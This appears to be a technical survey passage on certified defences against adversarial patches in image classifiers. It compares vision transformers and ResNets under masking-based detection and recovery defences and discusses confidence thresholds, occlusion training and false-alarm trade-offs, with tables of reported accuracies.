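The early evidence for transformers came from tests of heavy occlusion. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) reported in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* that some transformers still labelled up to 60% of ImageNet images correctly with a random 80% of each image removed, far more than convolutional networks did. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) found a similar advantage among CLIP networks, which learn by matching images with captions and come in convolutional and transformer versions. The two versions were about equally accurate on unobstructed vehicles, but the transformers did substantially better when the occlusion was scattered over the image, for instance as a grid or as rain.

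Scattered occlusion is a poor model of a defence's mask. For example, the digits on a road sign might fill 2×2 tokens of a 14×14 grid. If nine random tokens are hidden, the chance that they include all four digit tokens is about 1 in 470,000. If the defence slides a 3×3 mask over the grid, four of the 144 masks hide all four digit tokens, and one wrong answer is enough to lose the certificate. Even when a random 80% of the tokens are hidden, at least one digit token stays visible about 59% of the time. Tolerance of scattered gaps therefore shows that a network can classify an image from fragments, but not that it can do so when a whole region is hidden.

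In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues compared convolutional networks and vision transformers of similar size on contiguous regions of the image. They trained both on vertical bands for De-randomized Smoothing, the recovery defence that takes a majority vote over the bands. Each image has 224 bands, each 19 pixels wide. A 32-pixel patch can touch 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of them, and each of those could switch from the leading label to the runner-up. The defence therefore certifies an image only if the correct label leads by more than 100 votes.

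| Base classifier | Clean accuracy of the defence (it never raises an alarm) | Certified accuracy for recovery, 2% patch |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 18.3% |
| ViT-S | 63.5% | 31.6% |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 61.4% | 28.1% |
| ViT-B | 69.3% | 38.3% |

*ImageNet, band voting*

The transformers led by 13.3 points at the smaller size and 10.2 at the larger. On CIFAR-10, against a 4×4 patch, they led by about five points. Salman and colleagues explain the difference by noting that attention connects all the visible tokens in the first layer, while a convolutional network combines information gradually over many layers and has to process the blank pixels too.

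These leads probably overstate what a detection defence would gain, because keeping only a 19-pixel band hides more than 91% of the image, while a detection mask hides 5% to 8%. They also depend on how carefully the researchers trained the ResNet. The original De-randomized Smoothing paper reported 14.0% certified accuracy with the same bands. Salman and colleagues reached 18.3% with a ResNet-50, and they say that stopping training at the right moment makes a significant difference for ResNets. This 4.3-point improvement is about a third of the transformer's lead at that size.

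### The same masks on both kinds of network

Huang and colleagues made the most direct comparison under the one-mask test. They adapted Minority Reports to use PatchCensor's mask positions and ran it with a ResNet-50 that was almost as accurate on unmasked ImageNet images as their ViT-B. They blanked out the masked square for the ResNet and had the transformer ignore the masked tokens. They also fine-tuned both networks on images with random squares missing, each the same size as the mask.

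The paper's summary tables give the ResNet and the transformer certified accuracies of 56.3% and 69.4% on ImageNet, 83.3% and 84.1% on CIFAR-10, 54.65% and 83.71% on GTSRB, and 64.80% and 67.61% on Food-101. Not all of these pairs are directly comparable. The 69.4% is for the fine-tuned transformer, and the 67.1% in the paper's abstract is for the same network before fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, the summary compares an untuned transformer with a fine-tuned ResNet, which hides most of the transformer's lead. The GTSRB figures conflict with those in the detailed tables, which this section uses instead.

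| Dataset and patch | ResNet-50 → ViT-B, no fine-tuning | Transformer's lead | ResNet-50 → ViT-B, both fine-tuned | Transformer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2% | 56.0% → 67.2% | 11.2 | 56.3% → 69.4% | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 54.9% → 84.1% | 29.2 | 83.3% → 88.3% | 5.0 |
| GTSRB, 2% | 22.0% → 40.9% | 18.9 | 48.4% → 70.3% | 22.0 |
| Food-101, 2% | 60.4% → 72.3% | 11.9 | 64.8% → 67.6% | 2.8 |

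*Certified accuracy for one-mask detection*

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning removed most of the transformer's lead over the ResNet, and the ResNet did better against the largest patches. For a patch covering 25% of the image, fine-tuning raised the share of images certified from 18.5% to 65.6% for the ResNet and from 48.5% to 55.9% for the transformer. Huang and colleagues infer that a convolutional network fine-tuned for missing regions can be more robust than a transformer on simple datasets.

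The transformer's lead on Food-101 shrank partly because fine-tuning made the transformer worse. A defender would keep the better version of each network, and between those versions the transformer led by 7.5 points.

The vision transformer's leads on ImageNet and GTSRB are large mainly because the ResNet did badly, and there are signs that the ResNet's training was at fault. On ImageNet, fine-tuning cut its clean accuracy, ignoring alarms, from 80.6% to 75.5% and raised its certified accuracy by only 0.3 points. PatchCleanser's Cutout training had raised both clean and certified accuracy for a ResNet on the same dataset.

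Saxena and colleagues' road-sign results provide a check on this comparison. They trained a ResNet-50 on pairs of the defence's masks, and it certified 60.0% of their test images against a 2.4% patch under the stricter two-mask test. For the same patch size, Huang and colleagues certified 36.5% with a fine-tuned ResNet and 61.3% with a fine-tuned transformer, both under the easier one-mask test. The masks are of similar relative size, about 9% of the image for Saxena and colleagues if they followed PatchCleanser's recipe, and 8% for Huang and colleagues. The test images and input resolutions differ, so small differences in the results mean little. Still, a well-trained ResNet roughly matched the transformer on a harder test, which suggests that most of the transformer's 25-point lead over Huang and colleagues' ResNet came from training.

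### How large the lead is on ImageNet

Two studies from 2025 can be used to check the ImageNet figure. Zhou and colleagues ran the one-mask test on a ResNet and a plain transformer, using identical pixel masks. *CertMask* applied one mask at a time to networks that had all been trained with PatchCleanser's Cutout. Its figures are comparable with the others if they are read as one-mask certified accuracy.

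| Comparison | ResNet, certified | Transformer, certified | Lead in certified accuracy | Lead in clean accuracy, ignoring alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, no fine-tuning, 2% patch | 56.0% | 67.2% | 11.2 | 1.2 |
| Huang and colleagues, fine-tuned, 2% patch | 56.3% | 69.4% | 13.1 | 7.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 0.5% patch | 61.1% | 68.9% | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| *CertMask*, Cutout training, 2% patch | 69.8% | 75.5% | 5.7 | 2.5 |

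The ResNet in *CertMask* certified 13.5 points more than the fine-tuned ResNet of Huang and colleagues. Both networks have 50 layers, though *CertMask* uses a slightly revised design. The two defences used 48×48 masks against a 2% patch, but *CertMask* used far more of them, which should have made its test harder to pass. The gap between these two versions of nearly the same architecture is as large as the largest lead in the table.

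The *CertMask* comparison is the fairest of the four because both networks had the same occlusion training and neither lost much clean accuracy. The transformer led by 5.7 points, but it was already 2.5 points better on whole images, so only about three points of the lead reflect greater stability under masks.

*CertMask* also tested ResMLP, which reads an image as separate squares but has no attention. ResMLP certified 69.8%, the same as the ResNet, so reading an image as separate squares is not enough to produce the transformer's advantage when the defence paints its masks.

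The transformer's lead can be much larger on other datasets. Under the one-mask test with a 16-pixel patch, Zhou and colleagues' ResNet certified 62.9% on CIFAR-100 and 42.8% on GTSRB, 18.8 and 16.3 points below the plain transformer. The gap between the MAE and the plain transformer on GTSRB was larger still.

### Training both networks on their worst masks

*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* gives the broadest comparison under the two-mask test. Each network was trained with ordinary Cutout and then with the two-size version of Greedy Cutout. The table shows certified accuracy with 36 masks.

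| Dataset and patch | ResNet, Cutout → Greedy | Transformer, Cutout → Greedy | Transformer's lead, Cutout → Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% | 59.2% → 63.9% | 65.2% → 65.6% | 6.0 → 1.7 |
| ImageNet, 2% | 54.3% → 58.9% | 61.2% → 63.1% | 6.9 → 4.2 |
| ImageNet, 3% | 50.9% → 56.6% | 58.1% → 62.3% | 7.2 → 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 77.8% → 84.3% | 87.9% → 92.0% | 10.1 → 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 2.4% | 52.6% → 61.0% | 69.1% → 74.5% | 16.5 → 13.5 |
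| SVHN, 2.4% | 55.5% → 67.5% | 67.5% → 76.8% | 12.0 → 9.3 |

The transformer led in every row, but better training always reduced its lead. Against a 3% patch on ImageNet, the remaining lead of 5.7 points equals the ResNet's gain from Greedy Cutout. On SVHN, the ResNet trained with Greedy Cutout caught up with the transformer trained on ordinary Cutout. Retraining an existing ResNet could therefore provide a good part of the transformer's advantage, but would require several times the training computation.

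With nine large masks instead of 36 small ones, the transformer's lead against a 3% patch on ImageNet shrank only slightly, from 6.7 points to 6.5. The lead seems to shrink less when each mask hides more of the image, as Salman and colleagues' results with narrow bands also suggest.

Attention is not necessary for good certified accuracy, at least when the patch is small. ConvNeXt is a purely convolutional network whose designers modernised a ResNet, borrowing ideas from transformers. Trained with Cutout, it reached 55.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 3% patch, closing more than half of the gap between the ResNet and the transformer. Greedy Cutout raised this to 59.4%. Against a 1% patch, ConvNeXt trained with Greedy Cutout reached 66.5%, the best of the three networks.

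### Differences besides the architecture

ViT-B, the usual transformer in these studies, has 86.6 million weights, while ResNet-50 has about 26 million and the small ConvNeXt about 29 million. Size alone is unlikely to explain the transformers' lead, because Salman and colleagues found a large lead even between networks of similar size. Huang and colleagues tried three sizes of transformer on 1,000 ImageNet images. The smallest, with 22 million weights, had the highest certified accuracy under the one-mask test, although it was the least accurate on whole images. With so few images, a difference of a point or two could be chance, but there is no sign that a larger transformer has higher certified accuracy.

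**Pretraining data.** ConvNeXt trained first on ImageNet-22k, about 14 million images, and then on the usual 1.3 million. That could account for some of its advantage over the ResNet. Transformers seem to depend especially on large datasets. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026), a transformer generally did worse than a ResNet on occluded pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a much smaller dataset. The paper suggests it may be too small to train a transformer from scratch. A defender with little data probably won't get a transformer's advantage without a pretrained network.

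**Training recipe.** In ViP's experiments, better pretraining raised one-mask certified accuracy by 7.4 points for the same transformer architecture, more than the transformer's lead in *CertMask*. In the CLIP study of military vehicles, one of two transformers with the same architecture and input size tolerated occlusion better, which the study attributes mainly to stronger augmentation and better data. A fair test would train the ResNet with the best recipe available for it, and the results on GTSRB show how much can go wrong otherwise.

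Mask placement can favour one architecture over the other. A 5×5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image becomes 35 pixels wide when the image is enlarged to 224×224, the input size of these transformers. The patch can then touch four tokens along each side, so PatchCensor uses 64×64-pixel masks in 11 positions per side. Huang and colleagues used the same masks for the ResNet, although a convolutional network does not divide the image into tokens. With 11 positions per side, PatchCleanser's formula gives a mask width of only ⌈190/11⌉ + 35 − 1 = 52 pixels, so each mask would hide a third less of the image. The ResNet could probably have certified more images with the same number of these smaller masks. On ImageNet, both methods give 48-pixel masks for a 32-pixel patch and 12 positions per side, so the token grid does not explain the ResNet's poor result there.

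Painted masks put the transformer at a disadvantage because the 69×69 masks in the greedy training study do not line up with its tokens. A mask in the middle of the image covers 16 tokens completely and parts of 20 others, which then contain both paint and photograph. Dropping all 36 tokens would avoid the mixture but lose a 96×96 region. Training on painted masks presumably teaches the network to cope with mixed tokens, though none of the studies measures how well.

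A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares certified accuracy under the one-mask test while matching the networks' size, pretraining and occlusion training. The difference of five or six points in *CertMask* is therefore an estimate for typical off-the-shelf networks with the same Cutout training, and the effect of architecture alone could be smaller.

### Networks that use only small regions

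The choice of architecture reduces accuracy most when the defence needs a network with a small receptive field, where each final feature depends on only a small part of the image. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the last layers draw on nearly the whole image, so a patch can affect every feature. BagNet, a convolutional network derived from ResNet-50, prevents this by using mostly very small filters.

If each feature depends on a square r pixels wide, and neighbouring squares start s pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can change at most

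⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

features along each side. With r = 17, s = 8 and p = 32, that is six of about 26. The defence can run the network once and then mask groups of features instead of running it again for every masked image. This is much faster, and it is the main attraction of the approach.

A network with small receptive fields, such as BagNet, cannot easily relate distant parts of an object. Salman and colleagues list a standard ResNet-50 at 76.1% clean accuracy on ImageNet. Two recovery defences built on BagNet, Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard, reached 49.5% and 55.1% respectively. Against a 2% patch, they certified recovery on 7.1% and 26.0% of images. PatchCleanser certified 53.0% with a Cutout-trained ResNet under the two-mask test, but needed far more computation.

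Detection has the same problem. PatchGuard++ used a BagNet with 62.9% clean accuracy, ignoring alarms. A defence can't certify more images than its classifier gets right, so PatchGuard++ could not have reached the 67.2% that Huang and colleagues' untuned transformer certified under the one-mask test. Its certified accuracy was at most 39.0% for a 2% patch. PatchGuard++ raises an alarm only when a masked prediction disagrees with enough confidence. When Zhou and colleagues applied the same rule and threshold to an MAE, certified accuracy rose to 61.4%. Not all of this 22-point gain comes from the network, because the original defence masked features and the new version masked pixels.

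Defences of this kind are also hard to upgrade. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that Clipped BagNet is so closely tied to BagNet that it is difficult to substitute a transformer. In a transformer, a patch can influence every token after the first layer of attention, so the limit on how many features it can change no longer holds. PatchCURE, a 2024 defence that *MRCert* uses as a baseline, compromises by keeping the receptive field small in the early layers and letting the later ones use the whole image. The defender trades speed against certified accuracy by choosing where in the 12 layers to switch.

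### Missing content and adversarial content

Transformers tolerate blank regions well but may be worse than convolutional networks at resisting regions that an attacker has filled. Huang and colleagues cite *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021), by Gu and colleagues, as finding that undefended transformers are significantly more vulnerable to adversarial patches. They also mention Patch-Fool, an attack that targets the attention mechanism. A likely reason for the vulnerability is that a token with very high relevance scores dominates the weighted averages that update the other tokens, so a single adversarial token can influence the whole image. Salman and colleagues found that simple patch attacks easily broke undefended networks of both kinds.

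Differences in training also confound this comparison. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) summarises an experiment by Bai and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-50 and a transformer of similar size with the same augmentation and training settings. The two were then about equally robust to attacks, including patches made from textures. The transformer still did better on corrupted and unusual photographs, and further tests indicated that this was due to attention.

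The certificate already allows for an attacker who controls every prediction made while the patch is visible, so it holds however easily a patch fools the undefended network. A defence can therefore use a transformer's tolerance of missing regions without being vulnerable to patches on the images it certifies.

The weakness could still matter for uncertified images. Zhou and colleagues attacked one-mask detection with an MAE as the base classifier, using patches between 32 and 96 pixels wide. On ImageNet, the attack got past the defence on more than a quarter of the images at every patch size. The share of images that withstood it was close to the certified share, so few uncertified images withstood it. The experiment used only the MAE, so it is unknown whether a ResNet's uncertified images would withstand the attack more often.

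## Tolerating some disagreement to reduce false alarms

Under the strict rule, one wrong prediction among the dozens made on masked copies of a clean image raises a false alarm. Occlusion training makes such errors rarer. A defender can also keep the classifier unchanged and relax the rule to ignore some disagreement. The guarantee then still holds, but for fewer images.

### Ignoring predictions with low confidence

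PatchGuard++, the detection defence by Xiang and Mittal, raises an alarm only if some masked prediction differs from the unmasked one and has a confidence above a threshold τ, where confidence is the probability the classifier gives to the label it predicts. Otherwise, the defence returns the unmasked prediction.

The defence certifies a clean image if every masked prediction is the true label with confidence above τ. When an attacker adds a patch, the mask that covers it leaves the same pixels visible as on the clean image, so the classifier still predicts the true label with the same confidence and doesn't abstain. If the patch makes the unmasked prediction wrong, the two predictions differ and the defence raises an alarm.

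Suppose τ is 0.5 and 35 of the 36 masked predictions for a photograph are "beagle" at 0.9. If the last one is "foxhound" at 0.4, the strict rule raises a false alarm, while PatchGuard++ ignores that prediction and returns "beagle". But an attacker could put the patch under that last mask and, in the worst case, turn every other prediction into "foxhound" without an alarm. PatchGuard++ also loses some certificates on images whose masked predictions all agree. If the last prediction is "beagle" at 0.4, the strict rule certifies the image, but PatchGuard++ does not because it would ignore the only prediction that the attacker can't change.

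The table lists clean accuracy, counting alarms as errors, followed by certified accuracy. These are one-mask figures because PatchGuard++ masks groups of features one mask at a time.

| Threshold τ | ImageNette, 2% patch | ImageNet, 2% patch | CIFAR-10, 2.4% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96.9% / 87.7% | 62.9% / 28.0% | 84.8% / 68.9% |
| 0.7 | 96.6% / 90.2% | 62.7% / 32.0% | 82.5% / 71.7% |
| 0.6 | 96.1% / 91.8% | 62.1% / 35.5% | 80.2% / 74.3% |
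| 0.5 | 95.3% / 92.9% | 60.9% / 39.0% | 78.0% / 76.3% |

On ImageNet, lowering τ from 0.8 to 0.5 raises certified accuracy by 11 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2. Lowering τ further to 0.3 raises certified accuracy by another 6.4 points, to 45.4%, and lowers clean accuracy by another 4.8, to 56.1%. At τ = 0 the rule becomes the strict one, and the two accuracies are equal, at a value between 45.4% and 56.1%. On CIFAR-10 they are already nearly equal at τ = 0.5.

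### Relaxing the vote

Minority Reports tolerates some disagreement by combining the classifier's confidence values from neighbouring mask positions. In the full version of the defence, McCoyd and colleagues take each 3×3 block of positions and, for each label, discard the lowest of the nine confidence values and average the rest. The block votes for a label if its average reaches τ, and abstains if no label's does. The defence raises an alarm only if two different labels receive votes. As a result, one bad mask position rarely causes a false alarm.

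An image can be certified only if every block votes for the true label. On CIFAR-10, the 7×7 mask has 26×26 positions, which form 576 overlapping blocks. Wherever the patch is, every mask in at least one block should hide it, so the patch cannot change that block's vote for the true label. A vote for any other label then raises an alarm. If a block abstains on the clean image, the image cannot be certified, because the attacker can put the patch where that block's masks hide it.

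This argument can fail at the edge of the image. The masks stay fully inside the image, so only one of them completely hides a patch in the corner. A worst-case attacker controls the other eight predictions in that block, and because the vote discards the lowest value, the block could vote for the attacker's label. In practice, the strip of patch that shows past a shifted mask is only one or two pixels wide, so an attacker would probably gain little from it. Letting the masks extend two pixels past the edge would fix this, though the added blocks would probably lower certified accuracy slightly.

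McCoyd and colleagues report three settings of τ for a 5×5 patch, all with the same occlusion-trained classifiers. Alarms again count as errors in clean accuracy, which is listed first.

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest false alarms | 92.4% / 43.8% | 93.9% / 42.0% | 99.4% / 64.2% |
| Intermediate | 90.6% / 62.1% | 93.0% / 69.4% | 99.0% / 75.8% |
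| Most images certified | 78.8% / 77.6% | 85.4% / 84.3% | 95.1% / 94.9% |

The CIFAR-10 classifier gets 92.5% of whole images right, so false alarms at the first setting barely reduce clean accuracy. Moving to the second setting raises certified accuracy by 18.3 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.8. Moving from the second to the third raises certified accuracy by another 15.5 points but lowers clean accuracy by 11.8. The second setting looks like the best tradeoff unless false alarms do very little harm.

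At its lowest reported threshold, PatchGuard++ is within 1.5 points of the third CIFAR-10 setting on both measures. According to Xiang and Mittal, Minority Reports needs about 100 times as much computation as PatchGuard++.

### Clean accuracy that hides the alarms

These trade-offs are visible only because both papers count an alarm on a clean image as an error. McCoyd and colleagues say so in their definition. Xiang and Mittal do not, but their clean accuracy falls as τ falls while the classifier stays the same, so alarms must be lowering it. The 62.9% quoted earlier for PatchGuard++ is its clean accuracy at τ = 0.8, so the BagNet's accuracy ignoring alarms is slightly higher.

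Huang and colleagues report the base classifier's accuracy whether or not the defence raises an alarm, so they can describe their clean accuracy as equal to that of an ordinary vision transformer. They report 98.8% on full-size CIFAR-10 images. Certified images were 88.85% of all images and 99.83% of those without an alarm, so about 11% of clean images raised one. If alarms counted as errors, clean accuracy would be 88.85%.

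Li and colleagues also ignore alarms when they calculate clean accuracy. So do Zhou and colleagues, though they report false alarms separately. Their comparison table lists PatchGuard++ at 62.9% clean accuracy for every threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, although Xiang and Mittal's figure falls to 60.9%. In that table, changing the threshold therefore appears to raise certified accuracy by 11 points without reducing clean accuracy.

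### Certifying images whose predictions disagree

HiCert, a defence that Zhou and colleagues published in December 2025, also uses a confidence threshold, but in the opposite direction. It tolerates disagreement when it certifies an image and raises more alarms than the strict rule.

HiCert stays silent only if every masked prediction matches the unmasked one and has a confidence of at least τ. It certifies a clean image x with true label y if, for every mask m,

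f(x ⊙ m) = y, or the confidence of f(x ⊙ m) is below τ.

Wrong masked predictions are therefore acceptable as long as they all have confidence below τ. Suppose a patch makes the unmasked prediction wrong, and take the mask that covers the patch. If the prediction under that mask is y, it differs from the unmasked one and HiCert raises an alarm. If it is wrong, its confidence is below τ, so it either differs from the unmasked prediction or matches it with too little confidence. HiCert raises an alarm in both cases.

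HiCert certifies the beagle photograph that has one masked prediction of "foxhound" at 0.4, but it also raises an alarm on the clean photograph because the predictions disagree.

Zhou and colleagues tested HiCert and PatchGuard++'s rule on ImageNet with the same MAE, using 36 pixel masks against a 2% patch. The table's clean accuracies come from the paper's breakdown of the results and count alarms as errors.

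| Rule | PatchGuard++'s rule: clean accuracy | PatchGuard++'s rule: certified | HiCert: clean accuracy | HiCert: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 77.9% |
| τ = 0.7 | 81.2% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 81.2% |
| τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% | 42.4% | 82.0% |
| τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 13.7% | 13.7% | 82.4% |

*One-mask detection on ImageNet, 2% patch*

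PatchGuard++'s clean accuracy equals HiCert's certified accuracy, and vice versa, because each defence returns a correct label without an alarm under the condition that the other requires for a certificate. PatchGuard++ does so when every disagreeing prediction has low confidence, and HiCert when every masked prediction is correct and confident.

HiCert's certified accuracy of 82.0% is therefore not comparable with the strict rule's 69.3%, since under the strict rule every certified image is also free of false alarms. At τ = 0.8, HiCert raises an alarm on 56.5% of clean images, against 24.1% for the strict rule. At τ = 1, it certifies every image but also raises an alarm on every image, so the guarantee is valid but the detector is useless. The same trade-off appears on CIFAR-100 and the road-sign dataset GTSRB. At τ = 0.8, certified accuracy rises from 75.0% to 88.4% on CIFAR-100 and from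 74.3% to 91.7% on GTSRB, while clean accuracy with alarms counted as errors falls to 52.0% and 54.1%, respectively.

Some of the extra alarms are useful. Under the strict rule, 37.9% of the ImageNet images that the MAE mislabels raise no alarm. HiCert at τ = 0.8 reduces this to 6.1%, and its answers without an alarm are right 97.5% of the time, compared with 91.3% under the strict rule. PatchGuard++'s rule at the same threshold increases the share of mislabelled images that raise no alarm to 98.3%, because it ignores disagreement that would have exposed a mistake along with harmless disagreement.

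Zhou and colleagues also tested HiCert and PatchGuard++'s rule with the attack that got past the strict rule on more than a quarter of ImageNet images. They took 500 images from each dataset and optimised the patches against the undefended MAE. An attack counted as successful if any patched version of an image produced a wrong label without an alarm. In one ImageNet comparison at τ = 0.8, HiCert withstood the attack on 94% of images and the strict rule on 67.2%. PatchGuard++'s rule withstood it on 6.4% to 49.4%. HiCert withstood the attack on more than 80% of images across all datasets and patch sizes.

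This is weak evidence that HiCert is the better detector, since a detector that raised an alarm on every input would have scored 100%. HiCert probably suits a checkpoint where an alarm only sends a person to a human inspector, which is one of the uses that Zhou and colleagues suggest. A self-driving car would be of little use if it handed control back to the driver at half of all clean road signs.

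### Certificates for images that already carry a patch

*MRCert*, from October 2026, is a recovery defence, so it avoids false alarms by always returning a label. Its new feature is a certificate for inputs that arrive after deployment, when nobody knows whether an image already contains a patch.

PatchCleanser's condition can't provide this. Without the true label, the defence has to check whether all the two-mask predictions match the unmasked prediction. If a clean image passes this check and an attacker then adds a patch that changes the unmasked prediction, the mask that covers the patch still gives the old label, so the attacked image always fails. PatchCleanser would still return the right label, but could not certify it.

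MRCert applies different tests according to how many patches the input seems to contain.

1. If the predictions under every pair of masks match the unmasked one, it returns the unmasked prediction.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a first mask whose prediction stays the same under any two further masks, and returns that prediction.
3. If there is none, it looks for a pair of masks whose prediction stays the same under any two further masks.
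4. If that fails too, it returns the unmasked prediction.

An input that stops at the first step is certified if the predictions agree under every combination of three masks. An input that stops at the second step is certified if there is a first mask under which the prediction stays the same whichever three further masks are added. If a clean image gets the same label under every combination of four masks, the defence certifies both that image and every version of it with one patch. With 36 masks, this would require checking 66,711 different combinations, compared with 666 for the two-mask test.

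The stricter agreement lowers certified accuracy. For a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet, MRCert certifies 39.5% of clean images under its three-mask condition and 15.6% under its four-mask condition. PatchCURE, with the same network, certifies 53.4% under the two-mask test. Both have a clean accuracy of about 81%. However, MRCert can provide certificates where PatchCURE can provide none. Among ImageNet images that the network mislabeled because of a 16-pixel patch, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1%.

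The network is PatchCURE's vision transformer, initialised with MAE weights and fine-tuned with PatchCURE's scripts on images with one and two masks, but not the three or four that the new certificates require. *MRCert* suggests that a more specialised fine-tuning method might help, apparently meaning Greedy Cutout. Training should matter more here than in one-mask detection, because each added mask hides more of the image and multiplies the number of predictions that must agree.

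### Thresholds or occlusion training

A defender can change a threshold after deployment without any training, but reducing false alarms this way also lowers certified accuracy. On ImageNet with the MAE, PatchGuard++'s rule at τ = 0.5 cuts false alarms from 16.0% to 5.6% of correctly labelled images and lowers certified accuracy by 7.9 points. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their transformer on road signs with tokens removed, alarms on clean images fell by half and certified accuracy rose by 29 points. Under the strict rule, better agreement reduces false alarms and raises certified accuracy, so every threshold then starts from better values of both.

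Occlusion training may help a defence with a confidence threshold more than a strict one. Extra confidence on masked images that the classifier already labels correctly does not help under the strict rule, but PatchGuard++ and Minority Reports can certify an image only if the confidence is high enough. HiCert tolerates wrong masked predictions only if their confidence is low, and cross-entropy training penalises confident mistakes most. One of the images that HiCert could not certify shows a combination lock. With the dial hidden, the MAE predicts "padlock" at 0.95, which is above any reasonable threshold. Training might lower this confidence, though "padlock" is a sensible answer for that masked image.

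Training also changes the effect of a given threshold. The table shows results for the strict rule and HiCert on three networks, all with a 16-pixel patch and τ = 0.8. The last column counts alarms as errors and relies on the swap described above.

| Network and dataset | Strict rule: certified | HiCert: certified | HiCert: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ImageNet | 71.7% | 82.1% | 45.1% |
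| Plain transformer, ImageNet | 68.9% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 61.1% | 76.7% | 51.1% |
| MAE, GTSRB | 82.2% | 93.0% | 66.2% |
| Plain transformer, GTSRB | 59.1% | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| ResNet, GTSRB | 42.8% | 80.6% | 29.8% |

*One-mask detection*

On ImageNet, the MAE certifies the most images under both rules, but with HiCert it gives the fewest correct answers without an alarm. It seems to be less confident under masks than the plain transformer, so a threshold of 0.8 affects it more. On road signs, HiCert raises the ResNet's certified accuracy to that of the plain transformer. However, the ResNet raises an alarm on most clean signs, and only 29.8% of clean signs receive a correct answer without one. If a paper reports only certified accuracy, a threshold can hide a weak classifier.

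None of these studies varies both the threshold and the occlusion training. McCoyd and colleagues trained on occluded images at every setting. Xiang and colleagues' adjustable detector used a transformer with Cutout training, but they do not give its trade-off without that training. Xiang and Mittal describe no occlusion training for their BagNet, nor do Zhou and colleagues for their networks. Filling this gap would take little work. The same network could be trained with and without occlusion, and each version run once over the masked test images to record every label and confidence. Those records are enough to calculate clean and certified accuracy at every threshold.
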